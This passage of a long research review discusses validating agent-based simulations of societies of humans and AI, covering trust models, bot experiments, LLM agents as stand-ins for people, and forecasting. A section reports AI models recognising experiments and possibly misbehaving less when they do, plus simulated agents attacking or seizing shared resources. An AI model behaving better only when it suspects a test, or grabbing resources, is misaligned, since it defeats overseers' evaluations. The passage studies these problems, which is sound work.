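Verification, the check that the program does what its author says, works best on cases with a known answer. For instance, a balanced economy should stay the same if nothing disturbs it. A useful test for models of unequal power is to remove every advantage and give the simulated humans and machines the same rule. If the machines still come out ahead on average, the code contains a hidden advantage, perhaps in the order of turns. But a program can pass all such tests even if its rules don't match how people or machines behave.

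In an independent replication, a second team writes its own program from the description and compares the results. Rerunning the original code is easier but repeats any bug in it. If the two programs disagree, either one of them has an error or the description left something open, such as who gets the last unit of food. Replication matters more than usual for a society that doesn't yet exist, because the results can't be checked against real events.

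### When one study supplies both the settings and the test

Data enter a simulation through its decision rules. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (Kalluri, 2026) simulates teams of two to ten humans and robots that share a workspace. Each human's trust in the robots, scored from 0 to 100, rises when a robot succeeds and falls when one fails. Kalluri varied eight factors one at a time, with 500 runs for each, and compared their correlations with trust to those in a 2021 meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many earlier studies.

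| Factor | Meta-analysis (95% interval) | Model | Inside the interval? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot reliability | 0.60 (0.54 to 0.65) | 0.59 | Yes |
| Communication | 0.45 (0.37 to 0.52) | 0.41 | Yes |
| Transparency | 0.45 (0.37 to 0.52) | 0.38 | Yes |
| Warmth | 0.45 (0.37 to 0.52) | 0.34 | No |
| Collaboration rate | 0.27 (0.15 to 0.38) | 0.39 | No |
| Human expertise | 0.27 (0.17 to 0.36) | 0.14 | No |
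| Propensity to trust | 0.22 (0.14 to 0.30) | 0.15 | Yes |
| Experience with robots | 0.22 (0.14 to 0.30) | 0.06 | No |

Few of the models in earlier sections come with a comparison this explicit, and Kalluri reports the misses as plainly as the hits. But the same meta-analysis also supplied the settings for how fast trust grows and how much more a failure counts than a success, so the four hits are partly a result of fitting. A stricter test would set the rules from some of the studies and predict the others. Predicting a different kind of observation, such as how trust recovers after a breakdown, would be better still.

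The correlations also depend on how widely the experimenter varies each factor. A rule that gives a correlation of 0.60 gives only 0.35 when the factor varies over half the range. In a second experiment, Kalluri varied reliability only between 40% and 90%, and reliability explained 17% of the variance in trust instead of 35%, partly because three other factors varied too. The close match for reliability might not hold over a different range.

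The model clearly misses another pattern. According to Kalluri, the meta-analysis found that failures reduce trust about 1.5 times as much as successes raise it. In the simulation, total losses of trust were only 0.31 times total gains. Kalluri attributes this to scarce failures and mechanisms that repair trust, but scarcity can't be the whole reason. When robots fail seven times out of ten, a weight of 1.5 should give a ratio of $7 \times 1.5 / 3 = 3.5$, but the model gives 0.53. Something else must be adding a lot of trust, probably the robots' messages to the humans.

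In one scenario, simulated people work with robots that are 40% reliable. After about 33 simulated hours, in which a third of the tasks succeeded, average trust rose from 70 to 73. Kalluri cites a 2013 experiment in which operators adjusted their trust to a robot's real reliability within about 20 interactions, so the simulated people learn much more slowly than real ones. In a model of unequal power built on this trust rule, humans would keep trusting machines almost regardless of what the machines did, and their submission would result from a fault in the rule.

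### Two mechanisms behind one number

Suppose a survey finds that people hand over 60% of their tasks to AI on average. In one model, everyone hands over 60% of their tasks. In another, 60% of people hand over everything and the rest hand over nothing. Both models fit the survey. Now let skill fall by a tenth in each round without practice, as in the earlier example of delegation, and switch off the machines after ten rounds. In the first society, everyone has kept practising and can take over the work. In the second, 60% of people have a skill of 0.35 and the average is 0.61, so the humans' power to switch off the machines is much less useful. Distinguishing the two models requires records of individual people's tasks, because the survey average is the same in both.

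Modellers compare a simulation with several observed patterns together because a wrong model is less likely to match all of them than to match just one. If a wrong model has a 1 in 3 chance of matching each of four unrelated patterns, it has only a 1 in 81 chance of matching all four. The calculation holds only for patterns that the modeller didn't build into the model or tune it to reproduce.

Shirado and Christakis (2017), in *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments*, recruited 4,000 people online for 230 sessions of a colouring game. Each session had a network of 20 positions. Every player picked one of three colours, could change it at any time, and saw only their direct neighbours. The group had five minutes to reach a state where no two neighbours had the same colour, and faster groups earned more.

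Groups get stuck in this game because sensible individual choices can block each other. If a green player has one green, one orange and one purple neighbour, every colour produces one conflict, so changing doesn't help. The green neighbour may be in the same position. Someone then has to make things temporarily worse before the group can improve.

In most sessions, three bots took the places of three people without the players' knowledge. Every 1.5 seconds, each bot chose a colour that reduced its conflicts if it could. Some bots also picked a random colour 10% or 30% of the time. Shirado and Christakis combined the three noise levels (0%, 10% and 30%) with three locations: the best-connected positions, the least-connected ones and random ones. Each of these nine conditions had 20 sessions. The control condition had 30 sessions with humans only, and an eleventh condition is described below.

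Only central bots with 10% noise clearly helped. Groups with these bots solved 17 of 20 games, compared with 20 of 30 for humans alone, and the median time fell from 232.4 to 103.1 seconds ($P = 0.015$). This is weaker evidence than it would be from a single comparison, because there were nine. If no bots had any effect and the tests were independent, at least one P-value this low would turn up about 13% of the time. But the conditions also differed in an overall test ($P = 0.024$). Solution times were similar in a further experiment with 340 people who knew about the bots.

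In the eleventh condition, which had no active bots, the researchers worked out a correct colouring of the whole network in advance and fixed the three central positions at their colours in that solution. These groups did about as well as those with noisy bots ($P = 0.675$). Shirado and Christakis call the two methods equally effective, but a moderate difference could easily go undetected with 20 sessions of each.

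Fixed colours give the group part of the answer, while noisy bots break up deadlocks without any information about it. The solution time alone doesn't show which mechanism was at work, but the record of individual moves is more informative. Noisy bots made central humans more random and peripheral humans less so, and they reduced deadlocks even between humans who had no link to a bot. Rewiring the network halfway through could also separate the mechanisms, because the fixed colours might then be wrong, while the noisy bots should work as before. The distinction matters for power because only the fixed colours require somebody who can see the whole network.

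*Simple autonomous agents can enhance creative semantic discovery by human groups* reports that adding bots helped groups with a creative task, but acknowledges that part of the benefit may have come from the extra links the bots brought with them. A comparison group with the same number of links and no bots would show how much of the benefit came from the links.

### From an experiment to a decision rule

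A modeller could use the colouring game's human-only sessions and those with 0% and 30% noise to estimate how often people choose a colour that makes things worse, given how many neighbours they have and how erratic those neighbours are. The modeller could then predict the solution times at 10% noise before looking at them. A prediction close to 103 seconds for the central bots would be a success on data not used in the fitting, but still for the same game and the same kind of player.

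A later experiment gave bots something closer to power. In *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups* (Shirado and Christakis, 2020), 1,024 people in 64 networks played a public goods game, in which contributions cost the giver and help the group. When bots intervened in people's choice of partners, influencing who was in each person's set of neighbours $N_i$, cooperation rose from 60.4% to 79.4%. This gives a modeller data on how people respond to a machine that reshapes their connections for the group's benefit, but they might respond differently to one that isolated its critics.

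The fitted rule should also keep the differences between people. *Human-agent coordination in a group formation game* makes this point about mixed groups, whose overall outcome is hard to predict because human preferences vary. Suppose half the population always resists an unfair machine and half never does. A modeller who uses the average gives everyone a 50% chance of resisting in each round, and after ten rounds 99.9% of the simulated people have resisted at least once, compared with half of the real population.

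Researchers can also collect data by letting people control some of the actors in the simulation. Lin and colleagues reviewed 97 works on interaction between humans and simulations and sorted the human roles by analogy with the theatre, including director, actor and observer. The actor's role is the useful one for collecting data, because the program can record each choice along with what the person saw. But the humans in that survey are researchers using the software as a tool, and rules for a whole population would need participants who resemble that population.

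### A worker and an AI assistant

*From challenges to opportunities* (Ðula, Berberena and colleagues, 2024) simulates a software developer who can work alone or with an AI assistant. It is a system dynamics model of one worker rather than an agent-based model, but its rules could govern each human in a larger simulation. The researchers say they have not yet validated its predictions with human data. Comparing its parts with existing studies shows what validation would have to cover.

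Five coding tasks arrive each week, and the developer needs 8 hours for each. In week 5 the number rises to seven. The developer then turns to the assistant for the excess, but only as far as trust allows. Trust runs from 0 to 1 and starts at 0.5. The averages for two assistants were:

| Time per task with assistant | Backlog (tasks) | Weekly hours alone | Weekly hours with assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
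| 6.4 hours | 6.77 | 38.6 | 6.4 |
| 3.2 hours | 6.87 | 42.4 | 2.7 |

Ðula and colleagues conclude that a less efficient assistant might outperform a more efficient one, because people spend more time with it and come to trust it more. But the gain is a tenth of a task, and total working hours are almost equal. The developer also ends up with the largest backlog, about eight tasks, when the assistant needs only 0.1 hours per task. It is hard to believe that someone with too much work would neglect a tool that finishes a day's task in six minutes.

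The rule for using the assistant explains part of this. With two excess tasks and a trust of 0.5, the developer finishes one task with either assistant. This takes him $2 \times 6.4 \times 0.5 = 6.4$ hours with the slow one and 3.2 hours with the fast one, but he never uses the saved time to give the assistant more work.

The other part is a feedback loop through emotion. In the model, using AI makes the developer less emotionally and socially engaged, which makes him faster at the work he does alone. With the slow assistant, by week 20 he works about 38 hours alone and 7 with the assistant. The 7 hours with the assistant finish about 1.1 tasks, so if he keeps up with the seven tasks that arrive, he must do the other 5.9 alone, at 6.4 hours each instead of 8. On these rounded figures, roughly half of the extra output comes from his detachment and half from the assistant. A fast assistant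 takes fewer hours, so it causes less detachment.

The existing data are much more relevant to some of these assumptions than to others. Ðula and colleagues cite *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023) for the figure of 6.4 hours. In that experiment, 95 freelance programmers wrote a simple web server, some of them with GitHub Copilot, an AI tool that suggests code. Among those who finished, the Copilot group took 71 minutes on average and the others 161, a reduction of 55.8%. The same reduction would shorten an 8-hour task to 3.5 hours, with a 95% interval from 0.9 to 6.3. The model's "slow" assistant is therefore just outside this interval, and the "fast" one is close to the 3.5-hour estimate.

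Even so, 6.4 hours may be the better figure for ordinary work. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024), a randomised trial inside a company, found developers about 21% faster with AI, which corresponds to 6.3 to 6.6 hours. According to *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI-assisted programming, every later study of a broader population has found a smaller gain than the original experiment.

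The workplace model's most surprising result depends on the emotional loop, which has much less evidence behind it than the rest of the model. *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026) reports that little research connects productivity gains with developers' experience and well-being.

Ðula and colleagues compare one pattern in their model with a review of the literature. When people expect too much of an AI system, their trust in it declines with use. The model reproduces this decline, but it contains a rule that lowers trust whenever performance falls short of expectations. The agreement therefore verifies that the program works as intended but adds little evidence that the rule is right.

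A real test would randomly assign comparable developers a fast or a slow assistant and record their backlog, hours and trust every week. The model predicts that the fast group will use its assistant for less than half as long as the slow group and trust it less. The researchers should also time some tasks done without AI. If detachment makes people more efficient, developers should get faster at these tasks, whereas the skill-loss mechanism described earlier predicts that they will get slower.

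### Substitutes for a society nobody has observed

People in these experiments take part voluntarily and briefly, and the bots can't take away their livelihood. A modeller who wants to simulate lasting power has to supplement the experiments with indirect evidence.

Grimm and colleagues suggest running each major submodel alone to show that it gives reasonable results under all conditions that can arise in the full model. In a coexistence model, some of those conditions lie outside human experience. Researchers can measure in a laboratory how often people reject an unfair offer from a machine, but not how often they would do so after the machine had controlled their food for ten years. Testing submodels separately can also miss interactions between them. A rule for trust may fit working people well, and a rule for job loss may fit the labour market. But people who lose their jobs may no longer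 work with the machines and so have no new experience from which to update their trust.

Humans and machines already interact, sometimes with real differences in power. Tsvetkova and colleagues describe online auctions in which programs bid at the last moment. First-time bidders who lose to such a program become less likely to enter another auction. In a cryptocurrency market, human traders tend to buy after a bot does. Pricing algorithms can learn to keep prices high without communicating, and in experiments they also encourage collusion when they interact with people. These cases supply data on advantages in speed and information. They can't show what people would do if they couldn't leave, since disappointed bidders can stay away from later auctions. The programs also belong to people or companies that can switch them off.

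Experiments can assign unequal roles directly. In *Performance consequences of automated workplace control*, Dorner and Fellner-Röhling compare workers subject to a human's control decisions with workers subject to an algorithm's. Participants do a task that takes real effort and play a game that measures their trust in employers. This design isolates the effect of who exercises control, which a modeller needs to set the rule for when simulated people obey. A human employer is still above the algorithm, however, so the experiment does not show how people behave when no human is.

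History is the only source that covers generations. People have lived for long periods under landlords, colonial governments and slaveholders, and the records can suggest how resistance forms and when it fails. The rentier states mentioned earlier are one useful case. But the rulers in these records were all humans who aged and died, could not copy themselves, and needed other people at least as soldiers and officials. Every historical case has these limits, so studying more cases can't show the effect of removing them.

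None of these substitutes covers a situation in which machines no longer need people and people can't leave. Modellers have to assume how both sides would behave in it, so they should try widely different rules for that behaviour and report the results as conditional on those rules.

### What a coexistence model should publish

Grimm (2020), in *Summary ODD*, recommends writing the full description first, and ideally having others evaluate it, before shortening it for a paper. For a model of humans and artificial agents, the published material should include:

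- the full ODD description, with every advantage either side holds and, for language-model agents, the complete prompts and model versions;
- the code, and the results when both sides have equal power;
- the outcome of every run, separately for humans and machines;
- the source of each decision rule, including who the participants were, how long they took part and whether they could leave;
- a list of which data set the model's values and which data tested it;
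- the observed patterns that the model fails to reproduce;
- at least one rival mechanism that gives the same main result, and an observation that would tell them apart;
- the rules for which no data can exist yet, with the range of alternatives tried and the results for each.

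## Whether language models are valid stand-ins for people and for future AI

A language model will supply an answer even when the modeller has no data on how people would behave. If it is prompted to play a man whose food a machine has controlled for ten years, it will write out his decision to obey or rebel as fluently as it would an everyday choice. That answer is useful only if the model decides as people do. A model that plays the machine has to resemble AI systems instead, including ones that nobody has built yet.

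### Predicting one person at a time

Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue for using language models in place of human research subjects. Their main evidence includes a 2024 study of 1,052 people, a representative sample of the United States. Each person gave an interview of one to two hours, and a language model received the transcript and answered survey questions in that person's place. The model's answers were 85% as accurate as the participants' own.

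The 85% is the agents' accuracy divided by the participants' own consistency, not the share of answers the agents got right. People contradict themselves, so the researchers asked the participants the same questions again two weeks later to see how often they repeated their answers. If a woman repeats 80% of her answers and her agent matches 68% of her answers, the agent scores 68/80, or 85%.

Language models can also predict the results of experiments. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) reviews a comparison covering 70 survey experiments, in which the predicted effects correlated at about 0.85 with the measured ones but were too large on average. In a second comparison, covering 156 studies in psychology and management, the simulations reproduced up to 81% of the reported main effects, depending on the model, but also gave significant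 results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant in people.

Taken at face value, the last two figures mean that a significant simulated effect is about equally likely whether or not people show it. The method probably does somewhat better than this, because both figures are maximums and some of the human studies may have been too small to detect a real effect. Even so, it finds an effect in almost every case, so it is not much help in deciding which effects to look for in people.

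For now, Anthis and colleagues recommend the method only for pilot and exploratory studies, where missing an interesting possibility can be worse than pursuing a false one. They think the remaining problems are tractable.

### Too alike and too agreeable

One of these problems is that simulated people vary too little. In a game that Anthis and colleagues describe, two players each name a number from 11 to 20 and receive that many points. A player whose number is exactly one below the other's gets 20 more points. Someone who expects the other to choose 20 should choose 19, someone who expects 19 should choose 18, and so on. People's choices varied widely, with a median of 17, while the language models nearly always chose 19 or 20.

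Descriptions of different characters don't fully solve this. Hullman and colleagues cite evidence that when a model speaks as a member of a group, its answers are closer to what outsiders expect of that group than to what its members say. Models are also less consistent when playing a character with an unexpected view, such as a conservative who welcomes immigration.

Another problem comes from commercial training, which rewards models for being helpful. GPT-4 tends to trust other players more than people do and, unlike people, becomes more trusting when the prompt tells it to. In a simulation of unequal power, this probably favours the stronger side, since agreeable simulated workers will put up with an employer that real workers would defy.

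Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, reviewed 35 papers in which language-model agents interact. They think language models may make agent-based models harder to validate, for three reasons. Nobody can trace why a prompt produces a particular decision, and the same prompt may produce a different one on the next run. The models misrepresent social groups and may repeat findings from scientific literature in their training data. Their behaviour can also become erratic in situations unlike their training data, a particular problem for simulating life under powerful machines.

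They ask for three things from a validation: it should test the mechanism or outcome that the model is about, use data from people, and cover several runs. Many studies instead relied on whether the behaviour looked plausible, or on measures with only a loose connection to the mechanism. (The search dates from March 2025, and a single person classified the papers.)

### From correct answers to a correct society

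A simulated society could be wrong even if its individual agents were nearly perfect, as an example adapted from the sociologist Mark Granovetter shows. A machine runs a factory with 100 workers. One of them will strike alone, another will join if at least one colleague is on strike, a third if at least two are, and so on up to a worker who needs 99. The first walks out, the second follows, and eventually all 100 are on strike.

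If a simulation of the factory makes one small error, so that the worker who needed one striking colleague needs two, the strike ends with one person, even though the simulation represents the other 99 workers exactly. If every agent instead has the average threshold of 49.5, nobody strikes. The first set of agents could still score very well on a questionnaire about strikes, and the second set would score perfectly on a comparison of averages.

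Larooij and Törnberg left the interview study out of their review because its agents act in isolation. The study tested 1,052 agents separately, so its 85% result is not evidence of how they would bargain or organise a strike together. The agents also answered questions written by a researcher, whereas in a simulated society they would respond to each other's messages. After a few rounds, small errors in tone or trust would be part of every agent's input.

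A suitable test would have groups of real people and groups of their agents play the same game, then compare the groups' results.

### One persona in three formats

Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, changed how a prompt was formatted, a detail that most modellers would consider irrelevant. Two copies of a language model played a Prisoner's Dilemma for ten rounds. Mutual cooperation earned 3 points each per round and mutual defection 1 each, while a lone defector got 5 and the other player nothing. The prompt told both players that they were strategic and wanted to maximise their payoff. The researchers wrote this description as plain prose, a bulleted list or a table, and ran each condition 30 times.

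With GPT-5.2, the players cooperated 76 percentage points less often when the description was a list than when it was prose. The effect of format differed greatly between models:

| Model | Change in cooperation from persona format |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 76 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | about 77 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | about 36 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | about 1 point |

A gap of 76 points over 30 runs is far too large to be due to chance. The 1-point change is harder to interpret, because a model that nearly always makes the same choice will look stable whatever the prompt. A researcher who had tested only DeepSeek-V3.2 would have concluded that format doesn't matter.

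This result especially complicates simulations of mixed societies. A modeller might well describe the humans in short biographies and the artificial agents in bulleted lists of specifications. If the artificial agents then cooperated less, the format of their descriptions could be the cause.

Other changes had much smaller effects. Describing the game in moral terms raised cooperation, but changing how the prompt displayed earlier rounds mostly shifted it by less than 10 points. In a second simulation, of 100 social media users, showing agents ten posts instead of five raised the share of interactions between like-minded agents from 54.2% to 56.8%. Changing the length of the agents' memory made no significant difference. It would have been hard to guess beforehand which of these choices would matter.

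Ye and colleagues therefore propose an audit at three levels. The last column applies it to a hypothetical town with an artificial employer.

| Level | What to vary | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Language model, character, beliefs, memory | Run the workers on another company's model |
| Interaction | Who meets whom, in what order, and what they can see | Let workers talk before the employer announces wages |
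| System | Networks, institutions, size and mix of the population | Raise the number of workers from 10 to 100 |

All of these changes alter the society itself. The audit also covers changes only to how the society is presented to the model, such as formatting, synonyms or the order of instructions. Borah tested one such change on two models by replacing "king" with "Agent D" in SovSim.

If strikes occur only in well-connected towns, the modeller has learned something about strikes and should limit the claim to such towns, but if they occur only when the prompt uses bullet points, the finding is about the prompt. Nobody can test every combination, so Ye and colleagues match the amount of checking to the claim. They ask for the least when a simulation is meant to suggest ideas, more when it is meant to explain why something happens, and the most when it is meant to advise on policy.

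### Leading prompts and familiar experiments

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026), the largest check on the field so far, audits 576 simulation studies from 350 papers against six principles. In the September 2026 version, 91.1% of the studies break at least one principle, and only 14 studies clearly meet all six.

| Principle | Requirement | Studies that meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | Agents differ from one another | 85.4% |
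| Interaction | Agents respond to each other, not to figures the researcher made up | 92.6% |
| Memory | Agents retain information between rounds | 83.5% |
| Minimal control | The prompt doesn't push agents towards the result | 46.7% |
| Unawareness | Most of the tested models fail to identify the experiment | 37.7% |
| Realism | The comparison is with data on people, not only with a theory | 36.1% |

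The percentages exclude studies that didn't disclose enough to judge. Some requirements are also easy to meet. A study meets the first if it gives its agents any one of six kinds of attribute, such as a role or an age, but this doesn't guarantee that the agents vary as people do.

To test for recognition, the auditors gave the studies' prompts to six recent models and asked each one what the simulation was about. The models identified it in 65.2% of cases. The rate depends heavily on the type of study. For public goods and common-pool games, the family to which SovSim belongs, the published percentages imply 104 correct identifications in 114 attempts. For open-ended societies, such as Emergence AI's towns, they imply 12 in 48. (The auditors do not list either of these two simulations among their examples.)

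In an earlier test of older models on 39 papers, the average recognition rate was 50.8%. The auditors conclude that recognition is increasing as models improve, which is plausible, but the two rates come from different sets of studies. A model that can name an experiment when asked also won't necessarily use that knowledge while playing.

The audit's figure for leading prompts is less reliable. On average, the six models flagged 50.6% of the prompts as steering agents towards the result, but GPT-5.6 Terra flagged 72% and Gemini 3.7 Flash only 27%. Their agreement with human verdicts on 33 simulations averaged 0.49, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The models tended to flag even ordinary personality descriptions. Leading prompts are clearly common, but "about half" is a rough estimate. One example of a leading prompt is Hu and colleagues', which tells simulated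 workers that they feel anxious every day.

The auditors also reran five published experiments after removing the faults:

| Experiment | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of fake news | No instruction to show confirmation bias | Believers fell from 56% to 33% |
| Friends and enemies | Agents had to infer relationships from conversation | Stable groups of three fell from 61% to 34% |
| Telephone game | No instruction to pass the message on accurately | The meaning drifted faster |
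| Following the crowd | A discussion instead of a count of others' answers | Agents changed their answers less, and in some versions the effect vanished |
| Growth of a social network | Conversations instead of a list of friend counts | Some agents still gathered very many friends |

According to the paper's abstract, such effects "often vanish or reverse", but in the detailed results they mostly shrink. A third of the agents still believed the fake news, and the network result held. The telephone game comes closest to a reversal, because a chain that had seemed to pass the message on faithfully now distorted it. The auditors chose five experiments that had public code and broke at least one principle, so we can't infer from them how many of the other results would fail.

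The friends-and-enemies experiment gives the best evidence that recognition matters. It tests psychologist Fritz Heider's theory that people tend to share their friends' enemies. In the original version, agents often cited the theory in their reasoning and then followed it. When the auditors changed one feature at a time, preventing recognition lowered the share of stable groups by 26 percentage points, more varied characters lowered it by 14, and interaction alone made almost no difference. But hiding the relationships may also have led agents to misjudge who liked whom, which could explain part of the drop.

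In the fake-news rerun, agents that were not instructed to be biased rejected a false story about hurricanes at the equator because the model's training data covered the geography. In nearly all of these runs, every agent disbelieved the story within five rounds. This is a fault in how agents form beliefs, since a real population would include people who don't know where hurricanes form. The same fault can undo a ruler's information advantage, because simulated citizens who are supposed to know only what the ruler announces may also draw on facts from the model's training data.

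### When simulated answers count as evidence

Hullman and colleagues set out the conditions that must hold before a researcher can simply replace people's answers with a model's. The first is that the model was not trained on the experiments in question or on others of the type the researcher wants to generalise to. Otherwise its success on known cases overstates how well it will do on new ones. This condition is hard to check because companies rarely publish the training data of the largest models.

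Under the second condition, the model's errors must not disturb the quantity that the researcher wants to estimate. Suppose 60% of people obey an unfair order from a human supervisor and 50% obey the same order from a machine. A model that predicts 55% in both cases is exactly right on average and misses the effect entirely. In symbols, let $V(X)$ be the average human response to situation $X$, $\hat{V}(X)$ the model's, and $g$ a quantity whose average is zero at the true value of $\theta$. The requirement is that

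$$E\big[g(\hat{V}(X), X; \theta)\big] = E\big[g(V(X), X; \theta)\big]$$

for every value of $\theta$. When $\theta$ is a simple mean, $g$ is just $V(X) - \theta$. High accuracy isn't enough: in one demonstration, labels that were 90% accurate gave a bias of roughly 30%, and confidence intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so only about 40% of the time. Someone who could prove that the second condition holds would already know so much about people's responses that the simulation would be unnecessary.

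Hullman and colleagues prefer to combine the two sources and use a human sample to correct the model. For an average, one such estimate is

$$\hat{\theta} = \bar{Y} - \lambda\left(\bar{f}_{\text{same}} - \bar{f}_{\text{large}}\right)$$

where $\bar{Y}$ is the average answer of the human sample, $\bar{f}_{\text{same}}$ is the model's average prediction for those same people, $\bar{f}_{\text{large}}$ is its average for a much larger group from the same population, and $\lambda$ determines how much weight the model gets. Say that 60% of 100 people obey, and that the model predicts 70% for them and 66% for 10,000 others. The model regards the sample as 4 points more obedient than the population, so with $\lambda = 1$ the estimate is $60 - (70 - 66) = 56\%$. The model's tendency to predict too much obedience cancels out because it affects both predictions.

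Adding simulated decisions to human data has so far brought modest gains. In a study of moral dilemmas, adding 100,000 simulated decisions to 10,000 human ones was at most as useful as adding 1,275 more human decisions. There is also no human sample from a society under powerful machines that researchers could use to correct a model. Answers from today's workers can correct a model's errors about today's workplaces, but its errors about a world without human employers could be quite different.

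### A present model in the part of a future one

A study needs none of this human data when the language model represents an AI system. *The PIMMUR Principles* exempts studies that only examine how a group of machines behaves. But most readers of such a study want to know about other machines, the ones companies deploy now or will build later.

Existing results give little reason to assume that a model behaves like its successor. Under SovSim's kings, GPT-4o's agents preserved the pool, but GPT-5's did not. In Masumori and Ikegami's pairs of starving agents, GPT-4o usually attacked and GPT-4.1 never did. The later OpenAI model was therefore more destructive in one study and more peaceful in the other. In the persona experiment, behavior also differed between companies' models. Results from one model therefore support conclusions about that model, not about "AI agents" in general. A claim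 about later models needs at least a consistent trend over several generations, with the prompts unchanged.

If a model acts differently when it recognises a test, its behaviour in the test is real but may not carry over to other settings. GPT-4o attacked less often in the starving pairs when told that it was playing a game, but that difference could be due to chance. Another model might just as easily attack more often, treating the game as permission to plunder.

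If a model recognises most test runs as experiments, the results can understate how often it would misbehave in real use. Suppose a model seizes a shared resource in 2% of the runs that it recognises as an experiment and in 20% of the others. If it recognises 91% of runs, the experimenter observes a rate of $0.91 \times 2 + 0.09 \times 20 \approx 3.6\%$. In real use, with no experiment to recognise, the rate would be 20%. An experimenter can check for this difference by asking the model after each run what it took the situation to be, then comparing the seizure rate in runs it took for experiments with the rate in the rest. However, the model's answer may not reflect what influenced its choices.

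There is little evidence that a model's behavior in role-play predicts its behavior with real tools. Even a model's answers to questions can fail to predict how it plays a game, as they did for GPT-4o-mini in SovSim. The situation of an agent that controls a company's payments differs even more from the game, because the agent has an operator's instructions, a long record of earlier work and software that can fail.

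Role-play can overstate the danger from a weak agent. In a text world, an agent attacks by entering one word on a form. With real software, an attack might require ten steps in a row. An agent that completes each step 90% of the time would finish 35% of its attempts, while one that completes each step 99% of the time would finish 90%. The more capable agent would be much more dangerous in practice, even if both chose to attack equally often in the game.

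A direct test would present the same conflict as a question, as a text game, and as a task in a closed computer system with working tools. If the models that grabbed the most in the game also did so in the closed system, the game would have some value as a quick first check. The last step would be to compare these results with records of the same models in ordinary use, but the companies that run the models own most of those records.

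### What better models may and may not fix

Some faults should shrink as models improve. Models now accept inputs long enough for researchers to give an agent a whole interview instead of an age and an occupation, which reduced the differences in accuracy between demographic groups. Better planning would prevent errors like those of the short-sighted kings in SovSim. Sensitivity to format might decline too, although GPT-5.2, the main model in Ye and colleagues' experiment, was among the most sensitive of the four models.

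Models may well recognize experiments more often as they become more capable, because they will know more of the scientific literature and use it better. *The PIMMUR Principles* suggests using models trained only on old texts, which can't know about later experiments. This might help when the model plays a person, but it doesn't help in studying future AI, because a model trained only on texts written before, for example, 1950 is too unlike the systems people are worried about.

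Language models are agreeable partly for commercial reasons. A company that sells assistants has little reason to make them as stubborn, lazy or resentful as people under an unfair ruler might be, so researchers would probably need differently trained models to simulate such people. People also sometimes change their answers from one week to the next, which limits how accurately any model can predict them.

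In simulations of AI itself, each new generation of models is closer to the powerful systems being studied, but it also makes earlier results less relevant. GPT-4o's moderate behavior when playing kings is of limited use in judging a company that now runs a different model. Researchers therefore have to keep their prompts and code in a form that lets them repeat the whole experiment after each release.

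## What simulations can contribute to forecasts

A forecast states what will happen, how probable it is and by what date, so that anyone can score it later. Few of the models described so far produce forecasts, and most were built for other purposes. Epstein's *Why Model?* (2008) lists sixteen reasons other than prediction for building a model. He points out that plate tectonics explains earthquakes but can't predict when and where the next one will strike. Epstein, who co-created Sugarscape, also helped adapt its ideas to the land where the Anasazi, an ancient people of the American Southwest, once lived. He considers the result an explanation of their history but doesn't insist that it can predict anything.

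### Five purposes

Each purpose needs its own evidence. The claims in the last column come from earlier sections.

| Purpose | Evidence it needs | A claim about humans and machines that could qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Illustration | One clear example that works as described | Humans can keep 20 of a council's 100 votes and lose all influence over its decisions. |
| Explanation | Plausible mechanisms that reproduce known data better than rival mechanisms do | Slightly random bots helped people in the colouring game by breaking up deadlocks. |
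| Exploring possibilities | Checked code and a wide search through the settings | If people need means to resist, the same resistance can succeed early and fail late. |
| Comparing policies | A ranking that survives changes in the disputed assumptions | A country that imports its AI raises more from a tax on licence fees than from a tax on robots. |
| Prediction | Forecasts of unknown outcomes that beat a simple benchmark in several cases | There is a 70% chance that unemployment in occupations exposed to AI will exceed that in comparable ones in 2028. |

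A model that serves one purpose needs new evidence before it can serve another. The council example is a good illustration even though it uses no data. A researcher would need a real council's voting records to explain why it ignored its human members. Predicting its decisions would require a record of correctly forecasting votes before they were cast. The prediction in the last row adapts one of Chen's and adds an invented probability of 70%. It has the right form, but no past forecasts of this kind support that figure.

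### Counting runs

Suppose a modeller simulates a mixed society 100 times, assuming that machines are costly to copy, and 30 runs end with machines dominating humans. In another 100 runs, which assume that copying is cheap, 80 end that way. Pooling the runs gives 110 out of 200, or 55%, but only because the modeller ran both versions equally often. With 900 runs of the first version and 100 of the second, the same rates would have given 35%.

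Let $w$ be the probability that copying is cheap. If one of the two versions is right, the probability of domination is

$$P = 0.3\,(1-w) + 0.8\,w$$

which is 35% for $w = 0.1$ and 75% for $w = 0.9$. The simulation doesn't supply $w$. That number has to come from evidence about what it costs to copy and run AI systems. More runs would make the 30% and the 80% more precise but wouldn't change $w$.

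Both versions could also be wrong. Someone who gives each a 40% chance of being right, and leaves a 20% chance that neither is, can say only that the probability lies between 44% and 64%. Even the 30% is a probability only within the model, because it depends on how the modeller set the random draws.

### The Austrian economy as a test

Agent-based models have a forecasting record, mainly in economics. *Data-Driven Economic Agent-Based Models* (2024) traces it to a 1974 model by Barbara Bergmann, which fitted US statistics from 1967 to 1970. Fitting past data is easier than forecasting. In *Economic forecasting with an agent-based model*, Poledna, Miess and colleagues (2023) went further with a model of Austria that represents every person and firm. The firms belong to 64 industries, and all agents follow rules of thumb.

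The researchers set the model to the state of the economy in a given quarter, ran it 500 times for up to 12 quarters and averaged the results. They did this from 39 starting quarters between 2010 and 2019. The table gives the typical size of the error in forecasts of GDP, in per cent, worked out from the published comparisons:

| Method | 1 quarter ahead | 4 quarters | 12 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
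| Agent-based model | 0.51 | 1.33 | 2.97 |
| AR: predicts growth from the previous quarter's growth | 0.52 | 1.26 | 2.89 |
| DSGE: a standard central-bank model with optimising households | 0.51 | 1.36 | 2.78 |
| VAR: predicts eight data series from one another | 0.45 | 1.78 | 5.83 |
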